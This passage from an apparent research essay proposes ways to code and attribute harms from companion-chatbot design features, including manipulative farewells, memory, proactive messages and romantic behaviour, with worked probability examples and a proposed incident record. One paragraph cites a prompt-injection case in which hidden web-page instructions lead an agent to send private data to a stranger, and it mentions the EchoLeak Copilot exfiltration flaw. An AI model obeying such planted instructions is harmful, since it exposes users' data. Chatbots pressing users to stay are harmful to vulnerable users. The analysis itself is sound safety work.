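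The true probabilities may be higher, because warmth probably protected some people. The strongest dose seems to have put some participants off, and a few of them might have grown attached to a cooler chatbot. The trial's data alone can't set a useful maximum, because the upper bound is 1 when risks are this low.

None of this gives the probability that a warm chatbot caused someone's injury or death. An investigator who wrote "17% likely" in the record of a suicide would be treating a minimum as an estimate and applying it to a different outcome from the one it was calculated for.

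### Choosing the alternative design

The result also depends on what would have replaced the feature. The bound would probably be smaller if the comparison were with the unmodified model instead of a deliberately cold one. The 0.34 is for warmth and emotional topics together, and a company controls warmth much more directly than the topics.

In the student's case, the alternative could be a character that says good night, one that urges her to sleep before her exam, or no companion app at all. With no app, she might have spent the night scrolling through videos. If the character had said good night, she might have gone to bed. An investigator who says the feature caused her to miss the exam should therefore say which alternative they mean. The most useful one is usually the smallest change the company could have made, such as deleting one instruction, because a finding based on it also identifies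 a fix.

### Adding the chat log

A chat log can change the estimated probability that the feature caused the incident, because it shows whether the feature produced the message that supposedly did the damage. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) shows how information about an intermediate step affects the bounds on that probability.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sadness instruction raises the chance of a pleading message on a given night from 5% to 60%, and that such a message raises the chance of missing a morning exam from 10% to 30%. Suppose also that the instruction has no other effect on the exam, that neither step ever protects anyone, and that the two steps are independent. The risk of missing the exam is then 22% with the instruction and 11% without it, so the probability of necessity is 0.5.

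If the log shows that the student received a pleading message that night, the investigator can calculate the chance for each step separately. The chance that the message was necessary for the missed exam is (30 − 10)/30, or 0.67. The chance that the instruction was necessary for the message is (60 − 5)/60, or 0.92. Multiplying the two gives a 0.61 chance that the instruction was necessary for the missed exam. If the log showed an ordinary good night instead, that chance would be zero, no matter how clingy the character's instructions were.

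Here the message is slightly more likely than the instruction to have been necessary for the incident, because the chatbot might have pleaded even without the instruction. This doesn't make the message a better target for prevention.

### Vulnerable users

Defendants often point to a person's earlier troubles. These may show that the harm would have happened anyway, but they may also explain why the feature was dangerous for that person. Dohnány and colleagues argue that the psychological risks of chatbots come from an interaction between how the chatbots behave and how vulnerable users think, with each reinforcing the other. AIBM (2025), a policy report from the American Institute for Boys and Men, says that risk seems concentrated in heavy users, who are often vulnerable and isolated. If vulnerability and design do interact in this way, both can be but-for causes of the same harm.

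A population average can be badly misleading about a single incident. Green and colleagues cite an example in which a 50% increase in risk across a population consists of a fivefold risk for a tenth of people and a 10% increase for everyone else. The average gives a bound of 0.33, but the bound should be 0.8 for the vulnerable tenth and about 0.09 for the rest.

A feature can reduce harm on average and still be the likely cause of a particular incident. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give an invented example with two groups of equal size. To adapt it to companion chatbots, suppose a feature raises the risk of harm from 10% to 40% among lonely users and lowers it from 80% to 10% among the others. Average risk falls from 45% to 25%, so the simple formula gives a lower bound of zero. But if 100 people from each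 group have the feature, 50 come to harm, and at least 30 of them are lonely users who would have been safe without it. The lower bound is therefore 30/50, or 0.6. The numbers are extreme, but they show that a company can't rule out a feature as the cause of a particular incident just by showing that most users benefit from it.

For the same reason, trials of companion features would be more useful to investigators if they reported risks separately for people who were already lonely, depressed or heavily dependent on a chatbot. The trials would also need more participants, because risk estimates from small groups are less precise.

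### Features that act together

Two features can do much more harm together than separately. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about tenfold and asbestos about fivefold, but the two together raise it 50- to 60-fold. Green and colleagues warn that neither separate figure applies to someone exposed to both.

Suppose a harm affects 1% of users with neither memory nor manipulative farewells, 2% with only one, and 10% with both. For a harmed user who had both, removing either feature would have cut the risk from 10% to 2%, so the bound is 0.8 for each. The two figures add up to more than 1 because most of these cases needed both features. An investigator who divided 100% of the blame between them would understate how much removing either one would help.

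The but-for test can also miss causes. Suppose the app would have sent the student an alarming notification at two in the morning, which would have kept her up even if the character had said good night. Removing either the sadness instruction or the notification alone wouldn't have saved her exam, so each feature fails the test, although the company could have prevented the harm by changing both. Investigators should test likely combinations as well as single features.

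Some features may only bring forward a crisis that would have come later. Green and colleagues note that studies of most chronic diseases can't distinguish hastening a case from causing a new one. For a suicidal person, even a few weeks' delay could matter a great deal, because it gives others time to help.

### Hindsight

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. A reviewer who knows that a user died may read a message as sinister when it would have seemed merely sentimental the day before the death. This can lead the reviewer to overestimate both the role of the last message and how careless the company was.

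As a precaution, investigators can give reviewers conversations from harmed and unharmed users, with the endings removed, and ask them to mark where a feature seems to be affecting the user. If reviewers mark the unharmed users' conversations just as often, the apparent effect is poor evidence that the feature caused the incident. Before reading the endings, reviewers can also write down what they would expect to find if the feature had played no part.

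A feature can be a cause of an incident even if most users were unharmed. If 100,000 people use a chatbot with a particular instruction and three of them come to serious harm, the instruction is clearly not enough to cause harm by itself, but it may have been necessary in all three cases. To find out, someone would have to compare those users with similar people whose chatbot didn't have the instruction, and incident databases don't include such people.

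### Evidence from the case itself

Timing is usually the first evidence investigators have. *Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin, 2025) cites US rulings that give timing little weight by itself, but more when science has already linked the exposure to the illness. According to his mother, Sewell Setzer died moments after a chatbot's message and five days after his parents took away his phone. The message, the loss of access, or both could have contributed, given that timing.

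Repeated episodes are more informative than a single one. Suppose the student's log covers 40 goodbyes, and she stayed up after 18 of the 20 pleading replies but only 3 of the 20 ordinary ones. That would be good evidence that the pleas kept her up, because it compares the same person's behavior after each kind of reply. It wouldn't be conclusive, since the character might have pleaded more on nights when she already seemed reluctant to leave.

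A feature's dose is how strongly and how often it acted. A memory function that inserted nothing into a conversation can't have shaped that conversation, whatever it had stored. A character that pleaded every night for months is a more plausible cause of lost friendships than one that pleaded twice. But a stronger version of a feature doesn't always do more harm, since attachment to the warm chatbots peaked at a moderate dose.

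It also helps to know what happened after someone switched the feature off. If the student began sleeping normally within a week of an update that removed the pleas, that would support the claim that the pleas had kept her up. Distress after a removal is harder to interpret, because a user who gets worse may have been dependent on the feature. AIBM cites evidence of withdrawal-like symptoms when companion services shut down. Other things also often change at the same time, as when parents confiscate a phone and arrange therapy in the same week. The evidence is stronger if the problem returns when the feature does, though nobody should restore a suspected feature to a vulnerable person as a test.

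The user's own words can show why they acted. A message such as "I can't go to bed if you're going to be alone" links the student's decision to keep talking to the plea much more closely than timing does. Words written that night are generally better evidence than an explanation a year later, after a diagnosis or a lawsuit. But users can't see a product's settings, and they may mistake a warm tone for a memory feature. The student's message could show that guilt kept her in the conversation, but an investigator would still need the system prompt to tell whether an instruction led to the plea.

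## A coding record that names design features

A useful incident record would have separate fields for the user's words, the chatbot's message and the instruction behind that message, so that missing information in one field doesn't obscure the others. Medicine and aviation already have coding schemes that do this, and researchers have proposed one for AI agents.

### Codes for medical devices

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, publishes shared codes for reports of harm and malfunction. The seven types of code cover the device's problem, the component involved, the patient's symptoms, the impact on the patient's health, the type of investigation, its findings, and its conclusion about the root cause. The forum expects every report to include at least one code of each type (IMDRF, 2026). The US regulator, the FDA, uses the same seven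 types.

The problem code describes only what someone observed, and IMDRF (2020) specifies that it should leave out possible causes. Suppose surgeons remove an implant because its battery ran down early. The first report lists the battery as the component. If the manufacturer then finds that a faulty capacitor drained the battery, the final report lists the capacitor instead and gives component failure as the cause, but keeps the original observation.

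One of the worked examples in the 2026 guide involves AI software that checks chest X-rays. The software missed pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who later needed intensive care. The table compares the guide's codes with possible entries for the student's missed exam.

| Layer | X-ray software | The student's companion |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | False negative result | The character pleads when she says goodbye |
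| Component | Computer software | Farewell replies |
| Type of investigation | Review of device logs and hospital information | Review of the chat log and system prompt |
| Finding | Problem with AI training or validation | An instruction to show sadness |
| Conclusion | Cause traced to AI training or validation | Cause traced to design |
| Health effects | Worse pneumonia, delayed treatment | Lost sleep |

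The component term "computer software" is too broad for a chatbot because it would cover every feature. But the forum lets manufacturers add their own, more specific terms beneath the official ones, and these could include "persistent memory" and "farewell replies". The component code is essential because the conclusion codes are deliberately broad. Without it, "cause traced to design" would be little more informative about a companion than the MIT code "human, pre-deployment".

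Two of the forum's practices would work badly for companion chatbots. First, coders don't record a device's normal function as a problem. If an alarm correctly warns that a battery is low, they code the battery and not the alarm. Under that rule, coders might record no problem when a companion pleads because its maker instructed it to. A companion record should describe the output whether or not anyone intended it.

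Second, manufacturers investigate their own products and report the root cause. In one of the guide's examples, a patient's hip implant breaks in a fall during intensive sport. The manufacturer finds no production fault, and the coded conclusion is that the patient failed to follow the instructions. That may be fair for a hip implant, but a chatbot company could use a similar code for anyone who broke its terms of use, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did, and the record would then omit the product's design. Companies should supply the facts about their products, but someone independent should code the cause.

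### Aviation's four levels

Aviation's scheme covers decisions made long before an accident. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) sorts causes into four levels, working backwards from the crash. The first is the crew's unsafe acts, and the second is the preconditions for those acts, such as fatigue. The third is poor supervision, such as sending two inexperienced pilots into bad weather at night. The fourth is organisational influences, such as cuts to the training budget. The scheme builds on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when failures at several levels line up like holes in slices of cheese.

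Investigators had concentrated on the crew, whose actions are most directly linked to a crash. The last message in a chatbot incident attracts attention for much the same reason. In the student's case, the plea would belong to the first level, while the late hour and her stored remark about her father would belong to the second. The company's decision to keep the sadness instruction after testing a version without it resembles a failure of supervision. Its practice of judging versions by session length is an organisational cause.

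The detailed categories don't transfer well to chatbots because they describe human mistakes, such as misjudging altitude or breaking a flight rule. A chatbot that follows its instructions hasn't made a mistake of that kind. Looking for causes at every level is more useful. Shappell and Wiegmann also reject the idea that an accident has a single cause, and warn that even picking a "primary" one is fraught with problems. Jiao and colleagues had to pick one for each of their 1,331 incidents, so their totals leave out the other failures they noticed.

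### Causes of AI agent incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers. They sort causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to users and tools.
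- Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a misleading web page.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent notices information, interprets it, chooses an action or carries it out. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

For example, a web page might contain hidden instructions for an agent to send private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, and a weak filter in the scaffolding is a system factor. If the agent treats the hidden instructions as a request from its user, that is a cognitive error.

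System and contextual factors fit companions well. A sadness instruction and a rule for sending evening messages are system factors, and the student's exam and her remark about her father are contextual. Cognitive errors fit less well. Their definition includes doing something undesirable, so a plea could qualify, but calling it an error would hide that the character was following its instructions.

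The framework also links each kind of cause to the information an investigator would need. System prompts and records of changes to the product help identify system factors, and users' messages help identify contextual factors. A model's written reasoning can help with all three kinds, although it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email. Public information was enough to suggest causes of all three kinds, but not to show exactly how or why the agent had complied. Outsiders usually face the same limits when they study companion incidents.

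### The proposed record

The record below is a proposal that combines parts of these schemes. No database uses it, and nobody has tested it. It would start with an identification number, the product and its version, followed by nine fields:

| Field | What the coder enters |
|---|---|
| Harm | What happened to the user and when, with a separate entry for each harm |
| Output | The messages that seem to have mattered, or "none" |
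| Feature | One of the four features covered here, or another that the coder names |
| Setting | Whether the feature was on at the time, and whether it was on by default |
| Route into the product | Written in, selected by tests or training, or inherited from training text |
| Exposure | How long, how often and how strongly the feature acted on this user |
| General evidence | The best evidence that such a feature can have this effect, and in whom |
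| Case evidence | Signs that it did or didn't have this effect here |
| Other contributing factors | Events in the user's life, missing safeguards, other products and anything else relevant |

A coder would repeat the fields from "feature" to "case evidence" for each feature that might have contributed to the incident. The coder wouldn't assign each feature a percentage of the blame, because two features can both be necessary for the same harm. If one feature seems to have strengthened another's effect, the coder would note that under "case evidence".

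The coding record needs separate fields for "output" and "feature" because an incident can involve one without the other. The student injured herself during an outage, when the character wasn't sending anything. If the record required a harmful message, coders would have to either leave that incident out or attribute it to a message from another night.

Each entry would also carry a mark for how certain it is. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that reporters mark information as known, estimated or unknown. Companion incidents need a fourth mark, "alleged", because many of their details come from lawsuits. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend linking the first report to later ones, so that a coder can start with a news story and update the record if a court releases internal documents.

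Outsiders often can't see a product's settings, but they can find some evidence of them. A phone may still hold notifications with the times they arrived, help pages describe some default settings, and testers can open new accounts, as Rauh and colleagues did in their audit. However, a test account only shows how the app behaves on the day of the test, which may be long after the incident.

For everything else, the coder would enter "unknown". Medical-device reporters can submit a fully coded first report when they know only the device's name, because the scheme has codes for missing information. IMDRF notes that these codes distinguish missing information from a field the reporter skipped. But device makers can't use the codes that mean an investigation is pending in their final report. Without a similar duty on chatbot companies, fields in many companion chatbot records would probably stay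 "unknown" forever, though the records would at least show which facts companies most often withhold.

### Deciding whether a feature was a cause

A coder should list a feature whenever there is some reason to suspect it, then judge its role in each harm separately. The proposed rule is to code the feature as "contributing" only if the evidence supports all three of these statements:

1. The feature acted on this user before the harm.
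2. Features of this kind can have the effect in question.
3. A specific alternative design would probably have prevented this harm.

A feature's role is "possible" if there is evidence or an allegation that it acted, but the case that it was a cause is incomplete. Its role is "not a cause" if it was off or didn't act before the harm, and "unknown" if nobody can tell whether it acted.

Here is how the rule might apply to each of the four features, using invented examples:

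| Feature | Sign that it acted | Example | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic and relationship-seeking behaviour | The behaviour recurs across conversations, or the settings call for it | A man's AI partner writes for weeks that it would be hurt if he dated, and he cancels a date | Possible |
| Persistent memory | The chatbot uses a detail from an earlier conversation that the user hasn't repeated | The student's character alludes to her father while pleading with her to stay | Possible |
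| Messages the chatbot sends first | The user opens the app from the message | The character asks about the student's exam while she is with a friend, and she goes home early to answer | Contributing |
| Manipulative farewells | The user says goodbye and the next reply presses them to stay | The student stays up until four and misses her exam | Contributing |

The man's case is coded only "possible" because experiments have shown that warm chatbots increase attachment, but not that they make people give up dating. Memory is also coded "possible" because trials found it had little effect on average attachment, and none tested a chatbot that used a painful memory to provoke guilt. If the company's logs showed that the student usually went to bed after ordinary pleas but stayed up after pleas that mentioned her father, memory should probably get the stronger code.

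The two "contributing" codes apply to modest harms. Experiments on other apps have tested whether notifications bring people back, and De Freitas and colleagues showed that manipulative farewells keep people talking. In both examples, a small change would probably have prevented the harm. The app could have held its question until morning, and the character could have said good night. The farewell instruction would be coded only as "possible" for the student's self-injury months later.

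Under this rule, a coder could currently hardly ever mark one of the four features as contributing to a death, because no trial has linked any of them to self-injury. Relaxing the rule just to get more positive codes would be a mistake, but the general evidence doesn't have to come from a trial. A company could compare similar users with and without a feature, or find that serious incidents fell sharply after it changed a default. Until such evidence exists, many "possible" codes for the same feature would be a good reason to test it.

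### Features that every app has

Another objection is that nearly every companion app has a memory and an affectionate manner. These features would appear in nearly every record, so noting them might not help identify what caused an incident.

De Freitas and colleagues' audit of goodbyes showed that apps differ in how strongly they use these features, so coders should record how a feature behaved as well as whether it was present. An entry such as "pleaded after 20 of 40 goodbyes" is much more useful than "has farewell replies".

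Counting incidents also requires a denominator, the number of people who had the feature whether or not they came to harm. Suppose an app has 100 recorded incidents, and 60 of them involve users who received evening messages. If 60% of all its users received such messages, the incidents give no sign that the messages mattered. If only 20% did, the rate among those users would be six times the rate among everyone else:

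(60 / 20) / (40 / 80) = 6.

Lonely people may be more likely to leave the messages on, so the comparison would be more convincing if the company had turned the messages on for randomly chosen users or changed the default on a known date.

The denominator should be users, not hours or messages, because the feature itself may increase how much people use the app.

If every user has a feature at the same strength, researchers would have to compare the app with others or wait for the company to change the feature.

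### Sewell Setzer's death in the proposed record

Most of the entries below come from Megan Garcia's lawsuit. It settled before trial, so "alleged" is often the strongest mark available.

| Field | Entry | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death by suicide in February 2024 | Known |
| Earlier harms | Dependence on a character, isolation, worse schoolwork | Alleged |
| Output | Romantic and sexual messages; a last reply urging him to come to the character | Alleged |
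| Feature | Romantic and relationship-seeking behaviour, including humanlike mannerisms | Alleged |
| Setting | The feature was active in his conversations | Alleged |
| Setting | Whether it was on by default | Unknown |
| Route into the product | The character's description, the company's instructions, its training methods or the training text | Unknown |
| Exposure | About ten months | Estimated |
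| Exposure | Hours a day, and share of romantic conversations | Unknown |
| General evidence | Warm chatbots made adults sadder when conversations ended; no trial has tested romance or suicide | Known |
| Case evidence | A journal entry about being unable to go a day without the character; his death moments after its last reply | Alleged |
| Other contributing factors | Losing his phone five days earlier, anxiety and a mood disorder, no age check, no referral to crisis support | Alleged |

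The code for relationship-seeking behaviour would be "possible" for his death. For his dependence, it might come close to "contributing", because the trial by Kirk and colleagues offers some general evidence and the journal entry is consistent with it. But the trial's participants were adults, and no court has tested the journal entry or the other evidence, so "possible" is the safer code for both.

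The other three features would each be coded "unknown". Garcia has objected to Character.AI's memory, but the public accounts don't establish whether the app stored anything about Sewell or used it in these conversations. They also don't establish whether the character messaged him first or pressed him to stay when he said goodbye.

The last reply to Sewell doesn't meet the definition of a manipulative farewell, because he had written about coming to the character, not about leaving the conversation. Counting it as one because it was emotional and came just before his death would inflate the number of deaths linked to farewells and might lead a company to fix the wrong feature.

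Unlike the existing codes for the case, the proposed record separates the design from the boy's reliance on it and shows that the link between them rests on allegations. It also turns the gaps into questions an investigator could answer, such as who wrote the character's description and whether a version of the character without romance existed.

The record also makes it easier to compare possible fixes. Removing romance for minors might have prevented the attachment. A referral to crisis support might have helped on the last day, even after the attachment had formed. The missing referral is a failed safeguard, not one of the four features, but it may have been just as important. The record would therefore be one-sided if it named only the features or only the message.

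### What companies would need to keep

With the following records, an investigator could fill in most of the unknown fields:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Chat log with the time of every message | Outputs, replies to goodbyes and exposure |
| Dated versions of the system prompt and character description, with their authors | Whether someone wrote the behaviour in |
| Stored memories, and the conversations that received them | Whether memory acted |
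| Log of proactive messages, with the trigger for each and whether the user opened it | Whether a message brought the user back |
| Record of changes to models, reward labels and default settings | Whether training or testing selected the behaviour, and when |
| Results of tests with and without the feature | General evidence and the likely effect of an alternative |
| Number of users with each feature on, by week and age group | The denominator |

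Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete activity logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation begins or the setting is risky. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic's default retention period was 30 days, or up to two years for violations of its usage policies. Thirty days may be enough to investigate an agent that made a bad purchase, but dependence on a chatbot can take months to develop. By the time of a crisis, the company might have deleted the conversations in which it began.

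Keeping every conversation for years would create a serious privacy risk, since people tell companions things they tell nobody else. Removing names wouldn't fully solve this, because Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes work out who the data came from. A reasonable compromise would be to keep settings, change records and daily counts for several years, but delete conversation text much sooner unless the user or an investigator asks to preserve it. For example, a count of how often a character pleaded after a goodbye reveals far less than the conversations do.

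Companies will also worry that plaintiffs could use these records against them in court. That fear is realistic, since a plaintiff would want a document that calls a feature a contributing factor in an injury. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents thoroughly. They suggest confidential reporting channels, along with some public release of data to keep investigators accountable.

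Separating facts from judgements would help. The company would report that a feature was on, when it acted and how many other users had it. Independent coders would judge whether the feature contributed to the incident, and the published record would state that their code isn't a finding of legal fault. This wouldn't remove the company's legal risk, because the facts alone could help a plaintiff. But they could also help the company if, for example, its logs showed that memory was off and a coder could then change "unknown" to "not a cause".

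Voluntary reporting probably won't produce enough of this information, because the companies with the worst records have the most reason not to report. A regulator could require the same data from every large companion service, which would also make the denominators comparable across services.

### Testing whether coders agree

Coders will disagree about some of these fields, perhaps often, as Jiao and colleagues found with failure modes. Judging a feature's role could be even harder, because coders must imagine how the product might have worked differently.

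A test of the coding record could follow one already done on the aviation scheme. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) asked 125 safety professionals to classify 95 causes of real industrial accidents after a two-day training workshop, and again two weeks later. They found the scheme reliable both between people and over time, with slightly better agreement between one person's two attempts than between different people.

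That test was easier than coding companion chatbot incidents, because the researchers had already extracted the causes from the accident reports. Participants only had to categorize each cause, not find it or decide whether it mattered. The results were worse when 123 naval aviators used a US military version of the scheme to find the causes of two accidents. They agreed reasonably well on most of the codes that didn't apply, but not on the codes that at least half of them thought applied.

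Percentage agreement would hide that problem. Suppose two coders review 100 incidents and each marks memory as a contributing factor in 10, but only 5 of those incidents are the same. They still agree on 90 of the 100 incidents, because neither marked memory in 85. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.45.

A test of the proposed record could use about 150 incident files covering all four features. In some files, the suspected feature should have been off or the harm should have come first, to check whether coders blame features too readily. At least three trained coders would code each file independently and recode a sample two weeks later. The researchers would publish alpha for each field, along with how often coders agreed when at least one had marked a feature as contributing.

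Coders should code each incident from the public reports alone, then code it again with the company's logs. If agreement between coders rose sharply, the main problem would be missing evidence. If it stayed low, the coding rule would probably be unclear. Real files with complete logs will be scarce at first, so researchers would have to invent some, and these may be tidier than real incidents.

A field with an alpha between 0.67 and 0.80 would support only tentative conclusions. I expect coders to agree well on "setting" when they have the logs, and least on whether a different design would have prevented the harm. If agreement on that judgement stays below 0.67, databases should still publish the factual fields but leave the causal codes out of their totals.
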